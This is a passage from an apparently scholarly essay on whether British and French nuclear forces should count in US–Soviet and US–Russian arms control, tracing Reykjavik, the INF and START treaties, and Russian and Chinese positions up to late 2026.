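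At his press conference in Reykjavik, Gorbachev nevertheless said that he and Reagan had agreed to leave the British and French forces out of their negotiations completely. He added, as the Foreign Office minister Tim Renton later told Parliament, that these forces should remain independent and "could be further increased and improved" (Hansard, 1986). Two days after the press conference, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would stand firmly on "only the package". Until he gave up that position, his withdrawal of the demand depended on Reagan accepting limits on SDI.

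### Alarm in London and Paris

Britain and France had refused since the start of SALT to let the superpowers count their missiles, and Gorbachev had now conceded the point. Reykjavik still alarmed both governments, largely because Reagan had proposed a treaty there to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles. Britain was about to base its entire deterrent on Trident, an American ballistic missile, and the United States would have found it very hard to keep supplying and maintaining Trident for Britain after scrapping its own.

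Reagan had also told Gorbachev that missile defences would protect both their countries against "the ballistic missiles of third countries", and had offered to share the benefits. For Moscow, the third countries whose missiles posed a threat were Britain, France and China. Thatcher and François Mitterrand had both said they would not consider joining arms talks unless Soviet defences stayed limited. If the Soviet Union had obtained an effective American defence, it would have weakened the British and French deterrents far more than any method of counting their weapons.

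On the second morning in Reykjavik, Reagan went further, saying that if the superpowers began reducing their own weapons to zero and jointly told other countries to disarm, it would be hard to think of a country that would refuse. Gorbachev agreed. The two men were discussing the abolition of France's entire nuclear force with no French official present, although Mitterrand had objected for years to two foreign countries deciding what would happen to French submarines.

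Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet negotiator, saw Thatcher on 14 October. The Press' *Soviets still hope for N-arms accord* (1986) reported that Mitterrand would fly to London two days later for a working lunch with her, and that diplomats expected them to discuss the summit and their own deterrents. Antony Acland, the British ambassador in Washington, spoke to Shultz on 23 October. He was due to meet John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, on the 28th and convey Thatcher's view of the summit, according to Sommer's *Your Meeting with Ambassador Acland*. In November Thatcher visited Reagan at Camp David, and he publicly confirmed his support for the Trident sale.

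The records of the Reykjavik summit show that Gorbachev withdrew the demand in his opening presentation, which left the Americans little to refuse. Washington could still say that it had protected its allies, and a White House record shows that Reagan and the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, discussed the American refusal to include French and British weapons at the summit.

Thatcher also had doubts about the ban on medium-range missiles. In her memoirs, which Barton quotes, she feared that it would weaken the link between American nuclear forces and the defence of Europe, and leave NATO with no option between short-range nuclear weapons and all-out nuclear war. Michael Quinlan, a senior official in the British Ministry of Defence, had wanted the new missiles to fill that gap, which British and French submarine missiles could not do. Helmut Schmidt, the former West German chancellor,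 had wanted them as an answer to the SS-20, so he could accept having none if the Soviet Union removed its SS-20s.

The British government had supported zero in public but, Barton writes, privately hoped it would never happen. Gorbachev was now offering it. It is still unclear how far the two governments resisted him. Barton was waiting for British files from 1986 to 1988, and Wenkel reports in *Resuming European Détente and European Integration* that important papers on the last phase of the INF talks will stay closed for another twenty years.

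### Why zero was easier than a low ceiling

A ban rules out both of the usual ways to accommodate third-country missiles. The table applies them to the 162 British and French missiles, first under a ceiling of 300 missiles for each party and then under lower ceilings.

| Ceiling for each party | American missiles if the treaty counts the 162 | Soviet missiles if the treaty compensates for the 162 |
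|---|---|---|
| 300 | 138 | 462 |
| 162 | 0 | 324 |
| 100 | Impossible | 262 |
| 0 | Impossible | 162 |

Counting the 162 British and French missiles against the American limit becomes unworkable once the limit falls below 162. Under a ceiling of 100, they would exceed the limit by 62 even if the United States had no missiles of its own. Compensating the Soviet Union with extra missiles is still possible at a ceiling of zero, but the Soviet Union would then keep 162 missiles, as Andropov proposed in December 1982, and the treaty would not ban the class.

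Under a ceiling of 300, negotiators who disagreed about compensation could have settled on 20 extra Soviet missiles, or 50. At zero, even one extra missile would have left the Soviet Union with some and the United States with none, so Gorbachev had to choose between a ban and compensation. A ban also meant that negotiators didn't need to know how many warheads each British missile carried.

By the measure of the third-party share, though, Gorbachev gave up the claim just when it was strongest. The 162 British and French missiles equal 54 per cent of a ceiling of 300, but 162 per cent of a ceiling of 100. At a ceiling of zero the share is undefined, but the missiles remain and can still reach Moscow.

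The share is misleading because it compares weapons of only one class. At Reykjavik Reagan proposed a limit of 6,000 strategic warheads for each superpower. By Schroeder's count, the warheads on British and French missiles in the early 1980s equalled roughly 4 per cent of that limit. The submarine warheads the two countries planned for the 1990s would equal about 18 per cent. Banning medium-range missiles therefore removed the only comparison in which the British and French forces looked enormous, though they still mattered in the strategic balance and would soon matter more.

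### Untying the package

Gorbachev held to the package for four months after Reykjavik. Savranskaya and Blanton write that his fear of SDI faded over the winter, partly because Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe it would work. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from exile, argued at a Moscow forum for moving quickly on arms control, even if that meant negotiating on INF separately.

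The argument that persuaded Gorbachev was mostly about how little time Reagan had left in office. On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote to him that a major treaty on strategic weapons would have to come before Reagan left, and that to have any chance of one, Gorbachev needed to sign a separate INF agreement as soon as possible. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) also describes Gorbachev's goal as a START treaty in 1988 that would halve strategic weapons.

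The leadership met the next day. In the Politburo's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gorbachev complained that the Geneva talks were coming to a dead end and wanted to invite Shultz to Moscow. Andrei Gromyko suggested that they "tear the SS-20s from the package". He admitted this would be a step backwards, but said they would take it under new conditions. As foreign minister in 1983, Gromyko had called the British and French missiles part of NATO's common forces, but the Politburo now dismissed war with Britain or France as impossible.

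On 28 February 1987, Gorbachev announced that he would no longer insist on limits on SDI as a condition of an INF treaty. At Reykjavik the previous October, he had offered to leave out the British and French forces if Reagan accepted those limits. Schroeder, who finished her thesis in December 1987, dates the end of the demand from the February announcement rather than from Reykjavik, though both dates are defensible. She adds that Moscow reserved the demand for later negotiations, which doesn't fit very well with what Gorbachev had told the press in Reykjavik.

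In April 1987 Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also agreed to include the Oka in the treaty. The Soviet Union had tested this new missile only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. The two men left Akhromeyev out of the discussion because he was on record as opposing the idea. By the summer they had accepted a worldwide *double zero*, a ban on both medium-range and shorter-range missiles. This meant giving up the 33 SS-20s that the Reykjavik terms would have let the Soviet Union keep in Asia.

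### West Germany's Pershing IA missiles

The double zero created a new dispute about a third country's missiles. The West German air force had 72 Pershing IAs, an older type whose range of about 740 kilometres put them in the shorter-range class that the superpowers were now going to ban. West Germany owned the missiles, but the United States owned their nuclear warheads and kept them in its custody.

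The United States argued that a treaty between two countries could not limit a third country's weapons, as it had always argued about Polaris. Soviet negotiators answered that the warheads for West Germany's Pershing IA missiles were American. Their case was much stronger than it had ever been about Britain, because a British prime minister could fire British warheads without anyone's permission, while a West German chancellor could not fire a nuclear Pershing unless the Americans released the warhead. A treaty that ignored the Pershing IAs would have let the United States keep nuclear warheads in Europe for 72 missiles of a class it had promised to give up.

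The dispute held up the treaty until Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised that West Germany would scrap the missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. The treaty did not bind West Germany, so the Americans could say they had kept third-country systems out of it, while the Soviet Union still secured the missiles' removal. On 18 September 1987 Reagan announced a tentative agreement.

Kohl could make this promise because his missiles were useless as nuclear weapons without American warheads, which Washington could withdraw, so he was not giving up an independent deterrent. No British or French leader was in that position. West Germany gave up its 72 missiles, while France kept all 18 of its missiles on the Plateau d'Albion.

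Giving up the Pershing IAs had a drawback for West Germany, because Soviet missiles with ranges under 500 kilometres remained, and for the most part these could reach Germany but not Britain or France. In *Gorbachev's European Gamble*, published in the Los Angeles Times, a commentator expected future Soviet proposals to exploit differences between Bonn and its allies over these weapons. He also expected Gorbachev to try to divide France from part of West German opinion. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in the White House on 8 December (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*).

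### Why Gorbachev gave way, and whether Moscow had meant it

The best-documented reason Gorbachev dropped the demand is that he wanted the Pershing II out of West Germany. He called these missiles "a gun pressed to our temple" while preparing for a summit. American specialists thought the Soviets overestimated the missile's range and accuracy, but Gorbachev never believed them. His choices at Reykjavik also support this explanation. Reagan's interim offer would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Europe, enough for 33 SS-20s, but Reagan insisted that the American 100 could include Pershing IIs. Gorbachev said he was not interested in "palliatives". He preferred to remove all Soviet and American missiles from Europe rather than let both sides keep some, even though Britain and France would keep theirs.

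This doesn't explain why Leonid Brezhnev had rejected much the same bargain in 1981. The American missiles had not arrived then, and Moscow could hope that West European voters would keep them out without any Soviet concessions. By 1986 NATO had held together and the missiles were in place, so the Soviet Union would have to make concessions to get them removed. The failure to divide NATO is therefore probably part of the explanation. Gorbachev did not give it as a reason at Reykjavik, but he would have been unlikely to tell Reagan even if it was one.

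Zubenko thinks Moscow had used the British and French forces mainly as leverage. She writes that Gorbachev chose not to press the issue after the United States accepted zero. In the American record, however, Gorbachev dropped the demand first, in his opening presentation at Reykjavik, when Reagan's main proposal for Europe was still 100 warheads on each side. He clearly used the concession as leverage that weekend, since he kept bringing it up and asking for one in return. But a leader who was sincerely worried about British submarines would have done the same, because bluffers and honest negotiators both want their concessions to look valuable.

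Soviet leaders' remarks to each other are better evidence. On 18 January 1986, nine months before Reykjavik, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". If Gorbachev believed that, he had little reason to worry about 162 British and French missiles. The Politburo also dismissed the possibility of a war with Britain or France, but this deserves less weight than the diary. Gorbachev had by then already offered to leave the two countries out, and those present had an obvious interest in finding that the offer was safe.

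The Soviet military seems to have been less relaxed. Akhromeyev had accepted the Reykjavik terms only as part of a package that also limited SDI, and many officers saw untying that package as caving in to Reagan. Yet Savranskaya and Blanton call the Oka missile the most controversial issue in the negotiation. Marshal Sergey Sokolov, the defence minister, called giving it up a "state crime". The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 239 of these missiles. If the generals had believed they needed an SS-20 for every British and French missile, they would probably have fought at least as hard over that.

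The demand was probably sincere in that Soviet leaders disliked having British and French missiles aimed at them and thought it unfair not to count those missiles. Brezhnev had said so privately, and Henry Kissinger had privately seen his point. But Soviet leaders don't seem to have thought that their country would be unsafe without compensation. Gorbachev first offered to drop the demand in return for limits on SDI. When Reagan refused, Gorbachev dropped it anyway for a treaty that removed the American missiles and might help him get another on strategic weapons. He lost little by saving the demand for the strategic talks, where the new British and French warheads of the 1990s would give him a stronger argument than he had in 1987.

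## START and the dispute over weapons transfers

Soviet negotiators never got British and French warheads counted in START either, but they did get a rule on what the United States could supply to its allies. They had wanted such a rule since the first months of SALT. Although Washington always said it could not limit British submarines, it could decide whether to sell Britain the missiles for them.

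### The no-transfer demand in SALT

When the SALT delegations met in Vienna in April 1970, the Soviets were seeking a *no-transfer* provision, under which each party would promise not to pass the weapons covered by the treaty to other countries. They argued that without it, the United States could accept a limit on its own missiles and give more of them to its allies. Schroeder lists the three precedents they cited: an American proposal of 1957 to deploy ballistic missiles in West Germany, the plan for a multilateral nuclear force, and the sale of Polaris to Britain.

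The Polaris sale was the strongest example because it alone had given an ally strategic missiles that it could fire on its own authority. The multilateral force was a NATO scheme that would have stayed under Washington's direct control. Zubenko writes that its purpose in practice was to keep France and West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. By 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had realised how little support it had in Europe or in Congress, and it was never created.

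American officials had doubted whether to arm their allies. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara called national nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence and lacking in credibility as a deterrent", and some State Department officials thought the Polaris sale was a mistake. Washington made the sale anyway, and by the time of SALT President Nixon was much friendlier to the British and French forces. Moscow was therefore asking the United States to stop arming its allies when American officials had only recently stopped arguing about whether to do so.

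The two governments did agree on one ban in the ABM Treaty of 1972, which barred each of them from transferring missile defences to other states. The American delegation stated that this set no precedent for offensive weapons, and the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, signed the same day, contained no ban on transfers.

In SALT II the United States again refused a no-transfer clause but accepted a vaguer *non-circumvention* clause. In this clause, Article XII, each party promised not to circumvent the treaty through any other state or in any other manner. A no-transfer clause forbids a sale whatever its purpose, while a non-circumvention clause forbids it only if it defeats the treaty's limits, and the two governments may well disagree about whether it does. After the signing in 1979, the United States told its NATO allies that Article XII added nothing to the ordinary duty to keep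 a treaty. It said it would keep supplying them with weapons and technology and would decide each request on its merits.

Britain soon made such a request. It decided in 1980 to buy the first version of Trident and switched in 1982 to the larger Trident II (D-5). Both were submarine-launched missiles, which SALT II limited. American leaders supported the sale because they saw Britain's nuclear role as a worthwhile part of military cooperation, according to Burr's *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*. SALT II never came into force, so the two superpowers never had to settle whether the sale would have broken Article XII.

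### From compensation to the Trident sale

At Vladivostok in 1974, the Soviets dropped their demands about allied forces, and in return the Americans dropped their demand for cuts in Soviet heavy missiles. When the START talks began in 1982, the Americans asked for those cuts again. By Schroeder's account, the Soviets then felt free to renew their request for compensation for allied forces. They kept asking until the talks broke off in December 1983.

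During the same months, the Soviets were also demanding compensation in the INF talks. If Washington had granted one extra Soviet missile for each British or French missile in both negotiations, Moscow would have received 324 missiles to balance 162.

In October 1985, after the talks had resumed, Gorbachev proposed to halve the nuclear weapons with which each superpower could reach the other's territory. This was the Soviet definition of "strategic" weapons from 1969, and it would have covered the new American missiles in Western Europe. The United States could have kept some of them only by giving up more of its intercontinental missiles. Gorbachev also offered France separate talks and agreed that it "stands to reason" that nobody could discuss French forces without France.

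Three months later, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in stages. The first stage left British and French forces out of the American total but asked the United States not to transfer Trident missiles to Britain. The whole plan depended on both superpowers renouncing weapons in space.

The Soviet request that Washington block the transfer of Trident missiles was more dangerous to Britain than the old demand to count British missiles, although it required nothing of the British government. Under the old demand, the United States would have given up some of its own weapons and Britain would have kept all of its. Blocking Trident required no American cuts, but it could have ended the British deterrent, because to stay a nuclear power at sea after Polaris, Britain would have had to develop its own missile or find another supplier, probably France.

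Moscow soon stopped pressing Washington to block the sale. Once it had hinted in July 1986 that Britain and France could go on modernising their nuclear forces, the request had little point.

The allies continued to worry about START. After the Reykjavik summit that October, George Shultz said that the superpowers would not scrap all their ballistic missiles and "leave some other countries with them". This alarmed the French. Raymond Barre, a former prime minister, replied that France expected strong American pressure but was determined to keep its deterrent. In March 1987, when Moscow dropped the British and French forces from the INF talks, Marshal Akhromeyev added that London and Paris would eventually have to join the disarmament process.

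### What the 1991 treaty allowed

According to the State Department's *START Treaty*, START limited each party equally, to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Zubenko writes that the Soviet Union took the British and French arsenals into account when it calculated these ceilings. This may describe how Soviet planners decided how far they could safely reduce their forces, but the treaty did not allow the Soviet Union more weapons than the United States.

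The table compares the ceilings with the submarine forces that Britain and France were planning in the 1980s.

| | Britain | France | Together | START ceiling | Third-party share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 64 | 112 | 176 | 1,600 | 11% |
| Warheads | 512 | 592 | 1,104 | 4,900 | 23% |

In the late 1970s the comparable share of launchers had been at most about 7 per cent. Moscow thus accepted START without compensation for British and French forces, even though those forces would be larger relative to its own than they had been in SALT.

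The no-transfer rule is in the first of 38 agreed statements annexed to the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted on its website. The parties agree not to transfer strategic offensive arms limited by the treaty to third states. The statement exempts any "patterns of cooperation, including obligations" that already existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed. These arrangements are also exempt from Article XVI, which forbade each party to take on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty. Without that second exemption, Moscow could have argued that the agreement to sell Trident violated that article.

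The agreed statement doesn't name Britain, but both governments acknowledged that no other country qualified. The official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, describes what the exemption covered:

- Britain could buy Trident II and receive continuing American support for it.
- The United States would store Britain's spare missiles at Kings Bay, Georgia, and prepare them for use.
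- Britain could use American test ranges and tracking equipment.
- Britain could test and deploy the missile with any arrangement of warheads it liked.

In return, the United States had to notify Moscow of transfers. The agreed statements were also legally binding, whereas Semenov's 1972 statement recorded only the Soviet view.

Britain's freedom to choose its own warheads could have created a loophole in START. The treaty credited each type of missile with a fixed number of warheads, and neither party could test a missile with more. Britain was not bound by this rule, and it would be testing the same missile as the US Navy, with American help. In principle, the United States might have learned from a British test what it was not allowed to learn from its own. On 11 July 1990 the chief American negotiator promised that any missile launched from American soil would count as American and be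 subject to all the treaty's limits. Launches from British submarines would remain a matter for Britain alone. His Soviet counterpart said he was satisfied.

The promise dealt with only part of the problem, because British Trident missiles were meant for submarines. But it prevented the United States from launching a missile from its own territory and calling the test British.

### The statements of July 1991

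Moscow still worried that the exemption might be widened. Soviet negotiators first tried to restrict it to the D-5 missile and, when that failed, to submarine missiles in general. Washington "rejected categorically" any such restriction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*. The Americans insisted that they had a long-standing commitment to maintain and modernise Britain's deterrent, and that Trident was only the current example.

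The two delegations exchanged statements on the subject in Geneva on 29 July 1991, two days before the presidents signed the treaty. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991) gives both texts. In the American text, cooperation with Britain "currently includes" the agreement to sell Trident II, while in the Soviet text it "currently consists of" the supply of those missiles. The Soviet wording came close to the narrow reading that Washington had refused to accept, though "currently" allowed for other weapons later.

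The American statement also endorsed an assurance from Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, that the British force would remain "a minimum one in no way comparable" to those of the superpowers. American officials included it in deference to Soviet concerns about unrestricted help for British modernisation. Hurd gave no number, so Britain could have claimed to meet the assurance even in the worst case of 896 warheads, which was less than a fifth of the 4,900 that each superpower was allowed on ballistic missiles.

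The Soviet statement ended by warning that if the United States changed its cooperation with Britain so as to circumvent the treaty and alter the strategic balance, the Soviet Union would consider its supreme interests in jeopardy and claim the right to withdraw. This test required both circumvention and a changed balance, so a new sale that left the balance much as it was would not have met it.

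None of the statements exchanged that week mentions French forces or limits the growth of British ones. The warning, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991) also reproduces, concerned American help to Britain. If Britain had put more of its own warheads on its existing missiles while American help stayed the same, Moscow could have complained that Britain had broken Hurd's assurance, but the warning would not clearly have applied.

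In 1972 Semenov had claimed a right to build more submarines if the allies did. In 1991 Moscow threatened only to leave the treaty, which either party could already do if it judged its supreme interests to be in danger. The record of the final meeting contains no American objection. The Americans had objected in June, when the Soviets said they might leave START if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty, and had called that claim "without legal or military foundation".

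### Why supply was easier to settle than counting

A government can make promises about its own exports but not about another country's arsenal. Jimmy Carter made this point jokingly to Andrei Gromyko at a banquet during the Vienna summit of 1979. He asked whether Gromyko seriously wanted Britain, France and China in the next round of talks, and offered to be responsible for the first two if Gromyko would be responsible for China. According to Carter's memoirs, which Schroeder quotes, Gromyko "threw up his hands in mock horror".

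A rule on weapons transfers also left the American and Soviet ceilings equal, so the Senate could not object to unequal ones. Because the United States only had to report what it had transferred, no one needed to know how many warheads a British missile carried.

But a rule on supply had all these advantages in 1970 too, and Washington refused it then. The exemption is probably the main reason it could accept the rule in 1991. The treaty banned future sales to countries that were not already customers, but allowed the one programme the United States wanted to continue. In 1986, Gorbachev had asked it to stop that programme. Moscow had also become more willing to settle for less. Gorbachev had already stopped asking for compensation in 1986 to get other agreements, and in 1991 a fight over Trident could have lost him a treaty that cut American strategic forces.

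The rule still gave Moscow part of what it had sought since SALT. The treaty also barred each party from permanently basing strategic weapons outside its own territory, although submarines could visit foreign ports and bombers could be stationed abroad temporarily. Together with the INF treaty's ban on shorter-range missiles, these provisions ruled out both strategic and shorter-range American missiles in Germany. A new multilateral force armed with American submarine missiles would have violated either the ban on transfers or the ban on foreign bases. Of the three precedents that Soviet negotiators had cited in SALT, only the supply of submarine missiles to Britain could continue. The ban on foreign bases also met Semenov's 1972 demand that the Americans close theirs.

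The Soviet Union had to accept the same restrictions without an exemption. In a separate statement dated 31 July, it confirmed that it had no existing arrangements for transferring strategic weapons. The statement was meant for the final meeting in Geneva but was left out by mistake, and the Soviet foreign ministry handed it over in September. The American commentary concluded that, because the Soviet Union had no such arrangements, Article XVI prohibited it from starting any.

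None of this affected France much, because France built its own missiles and submarines. The United States had sold it KC-135 tanker aircraft in the 1960s, but START did not limit tankers. The treaty did prevent the United States from selling Trident to France as it did to Britain, because it had no such arrangement with France when the treaty was signed, but this did not slow France's existing programme. Under the plans of the 1980s, France was going to have more submarine warheads than Britain, and the United States could not prevent this by restricting exports.

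## Why Russia revived the demand

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia took over its role in the arms treaties. START had allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads. New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), the treaty also limited each country to 700 deployed launchers and 800 in total. Zubenko reports that British and French forces did not come up in the New START negotiations, although Moscow should have pressed the point harder than ever if those forces matter more as ceilings fall. Russia revived the demand in 2013 and has repeated it several times since.

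### The share at 1,550 warheads

New START counted the warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber, and ignored warheads in storage. The fair comparison is therefore with deployed British and French warheads, meaning those mounted on missiles or kept at bases with the forces that would use them. The table shows SIPRI's estimates of these for January of each year, alongside the full stockpiles.

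| Year and ceiling | Deployed British and French warheads | Share | Stockpiled British and French warheads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, New START: 1,550 | 460 | 30% | 525 | 34% |
| 2013, one-third lower: 1,033 | 450 | 44% | 525 | 51% |
| 2025, New START: 1,550 | 400 | 26% | 515 | 33% |

In 2025 Britain had 120 deployed warheads out of 225, and France had 280 out of 290.

The figures for 2010 fit poorly with the idea that a rising British and French share produces the demand. Moscow had accepted a share of 23 per cent under START, based on British and French plans of the 1980s. In 2010 it accepted 30 per cent without raising the matter. By 2025 the share had fallen, mostly because Britain had cut its deployed warheads from 160 to 120, but Russian officials were complaining more.

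Over a longer period, the share has risen more because superpower numbers fell than because the smaller arsenals grew. In 1983 France's 98 missile warheads equalled 1.1 per cent of a superpower's 9,000. In 2025 France's 280 deployed warheads, which include weapons for aircraft, equalled 18 per cent of 1,550. The French figure had nearly tripled, while the superpower figure had fallen to about a sixth of its 1983 level.

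The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* estimated the American arsenal at about 3,708 warheads in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. The British and French stockpiles combined come to 14 per cent of that figure. Dividing them by a ceiling that covers only deployed warheads gives 33 per cent, but that compares total stockpiles with deployed warheads alone.

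### From Obama's offer to the end of New START

In June 2013 President Barack Obama proposed that the United States and Russia make cuts of up to a third below New START's limits. Russian officials were sceptical. Zubenko writes that they tied any further cuts to wider security concerns, including the need to bring in other nuclear-armed states such as Britain and France.

Compensating Russia for British and French warheads would have cancelled almost all of its reduction. A cut of one-third would have brought Russia and the United States down to about 1,033 warheads each. If Russia had received one extra warhead for each of the 450 that Britain and France had deployed, it could have kept 1,483, only 67 fewer than it was already allowed. If the treaty had instead counted the 450 on the Western side, the United States could have kept 583 warheads to Russia's 1,033, and no president could have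 expected two-thirds of the Senate to approve that.

Russia demanded much less when deciding whether to keep the existing limit. After Russia and the United States had come down to New START's ceilings in 2018, Russia argued that any follow-up agreement should take British and French forces into account. But in 2021 it agreed to extend New START by five years without any allowance for those forces.

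Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He said earlier treaties had been made in a climate of trust that no longer existed, and he again raised the British and French arsenals. Russia's foreign ministry nevertheless said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Putin complained about the allies' weapons but, unlike Semenov in 1972, did not claim that his country was entitled to more of its own.

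New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits for at least a year while the two governments worked on a replacement. Russia was thus again willing to accept a limit of 1,550 warheads without compensation for British and French forces. President Donald Trump rejected the offer, as Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

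### What Russian officials asked for in 2026

Some Russian officials wanted Britain and France included in arms control talks. In January Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna, said that both countries should join as soon as work began on a new agreement, according to Lenta.ru. Days after the treaty expired, Gennady Gatilov, the Russian ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said in a speech that Russia would take part in wider talks if Britain and France did too. He described the two countries as military allies of the United States within NATO, "which calls itself a nuclear alliance", according to an agency report carried by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Andrei Gromyko had based the Soviet case on the same point in 1983.

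On 20 October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that it was for Russia to talk to the Americans, but that the two could not ignore European arsenals, above all those of Britain and France, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026). The next day, according to AiF's *Песков рассказал о позициях России, США и Китая по ядерному разоружению* (2026), he said that Washington wanted three-way talks with China, Beijing did not, and Russia was ready for either arrangement. He did not ask for British and French negotiators, and neither arrangement would include them.

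Alexei Meshkov, a senator and former ambassador to France, returned to the simple argument about total numbers. When a journalist asked whether Russia still wanted the British and French arsenals taken into account, he called this a correct and fair demand, and said it would be essential to add up the total Western potential if reductions ever resumed. *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии* (Aleshin, 2026) reported the interview on 4 December.

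It matters a good deal which of these Moscow means. If Britain and France were parties to the talks, they could refuse any limit they disliked. Under Meshkov's rule, they would not have to attend, and the United States would have to make room for their warheads. If the West as a whole were limited to 1,550 deployed warheads and Britain and France had 400, the United States could deploy 1,150. Peskov's wording could cover anything from a sentence in a communiqué to full compensation. None of these officials gave a number or a method of counting, and Yuri Andropov's offers of 1982 and 1983 were far more exact.

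Meshkov also claimed that the British and French arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. SIPRI's estimates don't support this for the New START years, when the combined British and French stockpile fell slightly, from 525 to 515 warheads. He had a better case about the two countries' plans.

### British and French answers

Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads, but in 2021 it raised the cap to 260 and stopped publishing how many it had deployed. In a speech on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that France would increase its number of warheads and would no longer disclose the total.

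These decisions will probably raise the share again. At a ceiling of 1,550, each additional 100 deployed warheads adds about 6.5 percentage points. Secrecy will also make the forces harder to count, as it did in 1983.

Macron also offered to include European allies in French nuclear exercises and said they might host French nuclear-capable aircraft for limited periods. He kept the decision to fire for the French president alone. France was already preparing its Luxeuil air base before the speech, according to Zubenko, to receive 40 Rafale aircraft and a new hypersonic missile by 2035.

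This makes it harder for France to repeat its old answer to Moscow, that its missiles defend only its own vital interests. A Russian planner can now reasonably count French weapons among those that protect Poland or Germany. But France has taken on this role partly because Europeans doubt that the United States would defend them, so it is odd to count French warheads toward an American limit.

Neither Britain nor France wants to join talks on strategic weapons. Zubenko finds them more interested in reducing the risk of an accidental war and, in the longer run, in limits on conventional forces and on Russian missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says they are staying out mainly because their arsenals are small. The think tank's *From declaration to feasibility* adds that European governments fear Washington might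 make concessions to Russia over Ukraine to get an arms control deal.

Ulyanov said that France had declared itself willing to consider joining only if Russia and the United States reduced their arsenals first, which he called a veiled form of categorical refusal. He was not neutral, but the condition he described is close to the one François Mitterrand set in 1983, and neither specified how large the reductions had to be. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, and the whole American stockpile, including warheads in storage, is now less than half of the 9,000 that Mitterrand complained about. Most people would call these reductions considerable, yet France is still waiting for more. Ulyanov's criticism was therefore partly fair, although Mitterrand had also asked for limits on conventional forces and missile defences, which never came. Since February 2026, France can also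 reply more simply that no treaty prevents Russia and the United States from building back up.

### The American demand about China

The United States also objects to leaving a third country out of arms control. The Trump administration justified letting New START lapse by calling it obsolete without China, RTVE reports, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include Beijing. By SIPRI's figures, China's arsenal grew from between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 to more than 600 in 2026. The Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030.

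Beijing's answer resembles the French one. China has long argued that its arsenal is too far behind the Russian and American arsenals for it to join arms talks, according to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). Chinese officials say the two largest nuclear powers have "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce first. Those two have cut their arsenals by well over the half that China once asked for, but China has not joined talks.

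How large China's arsenal looks depends heavily on what one counts. Its 600 stockpiled warheads equal 39 per cent of New START's warhead ceiling, more than the British and French stockpiles together. But SIPRI estimated that China had only about two dozen warheads deployed in January 2025, less than 2 per cent of the ceiling. Counting deployed rather than stockpiled warheads changes the combined British and French share by only seven percentage points. New START also limits deployed missiles and bombers to 700. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited by ECFR, thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that limit even if it put a missile in every launcher it has.

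The American demand to include China differs from the Russian demand to include Britain and France, because China has no obligation to fight for either party and its missiles could reach both. Still, an American official who wants enough warheads to deter Russia and China together is reasoning as Soviet negotiators did when they asked for equal security. If Washington asked for 600 more warheads than Russia because of China, and Moscow asked for 400 more than the United States because of Britain and France, no treaty could satisfy both. So far, Washington has asked for China's participation but not for extra warheads as compensation.

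China won't negotiate until the United States and Russia have cut deeply, and Washington doesn't want to negotiate cuts with Russia unless China takes part. Russia and France are in much the same deadlock, if Ulyanov described the French condition correctly. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

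### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump had wanted to start three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons. The leaders issued a declaration of four short points. In the last, on nuclear weapons, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits or timetable and does not mention Britain or France.

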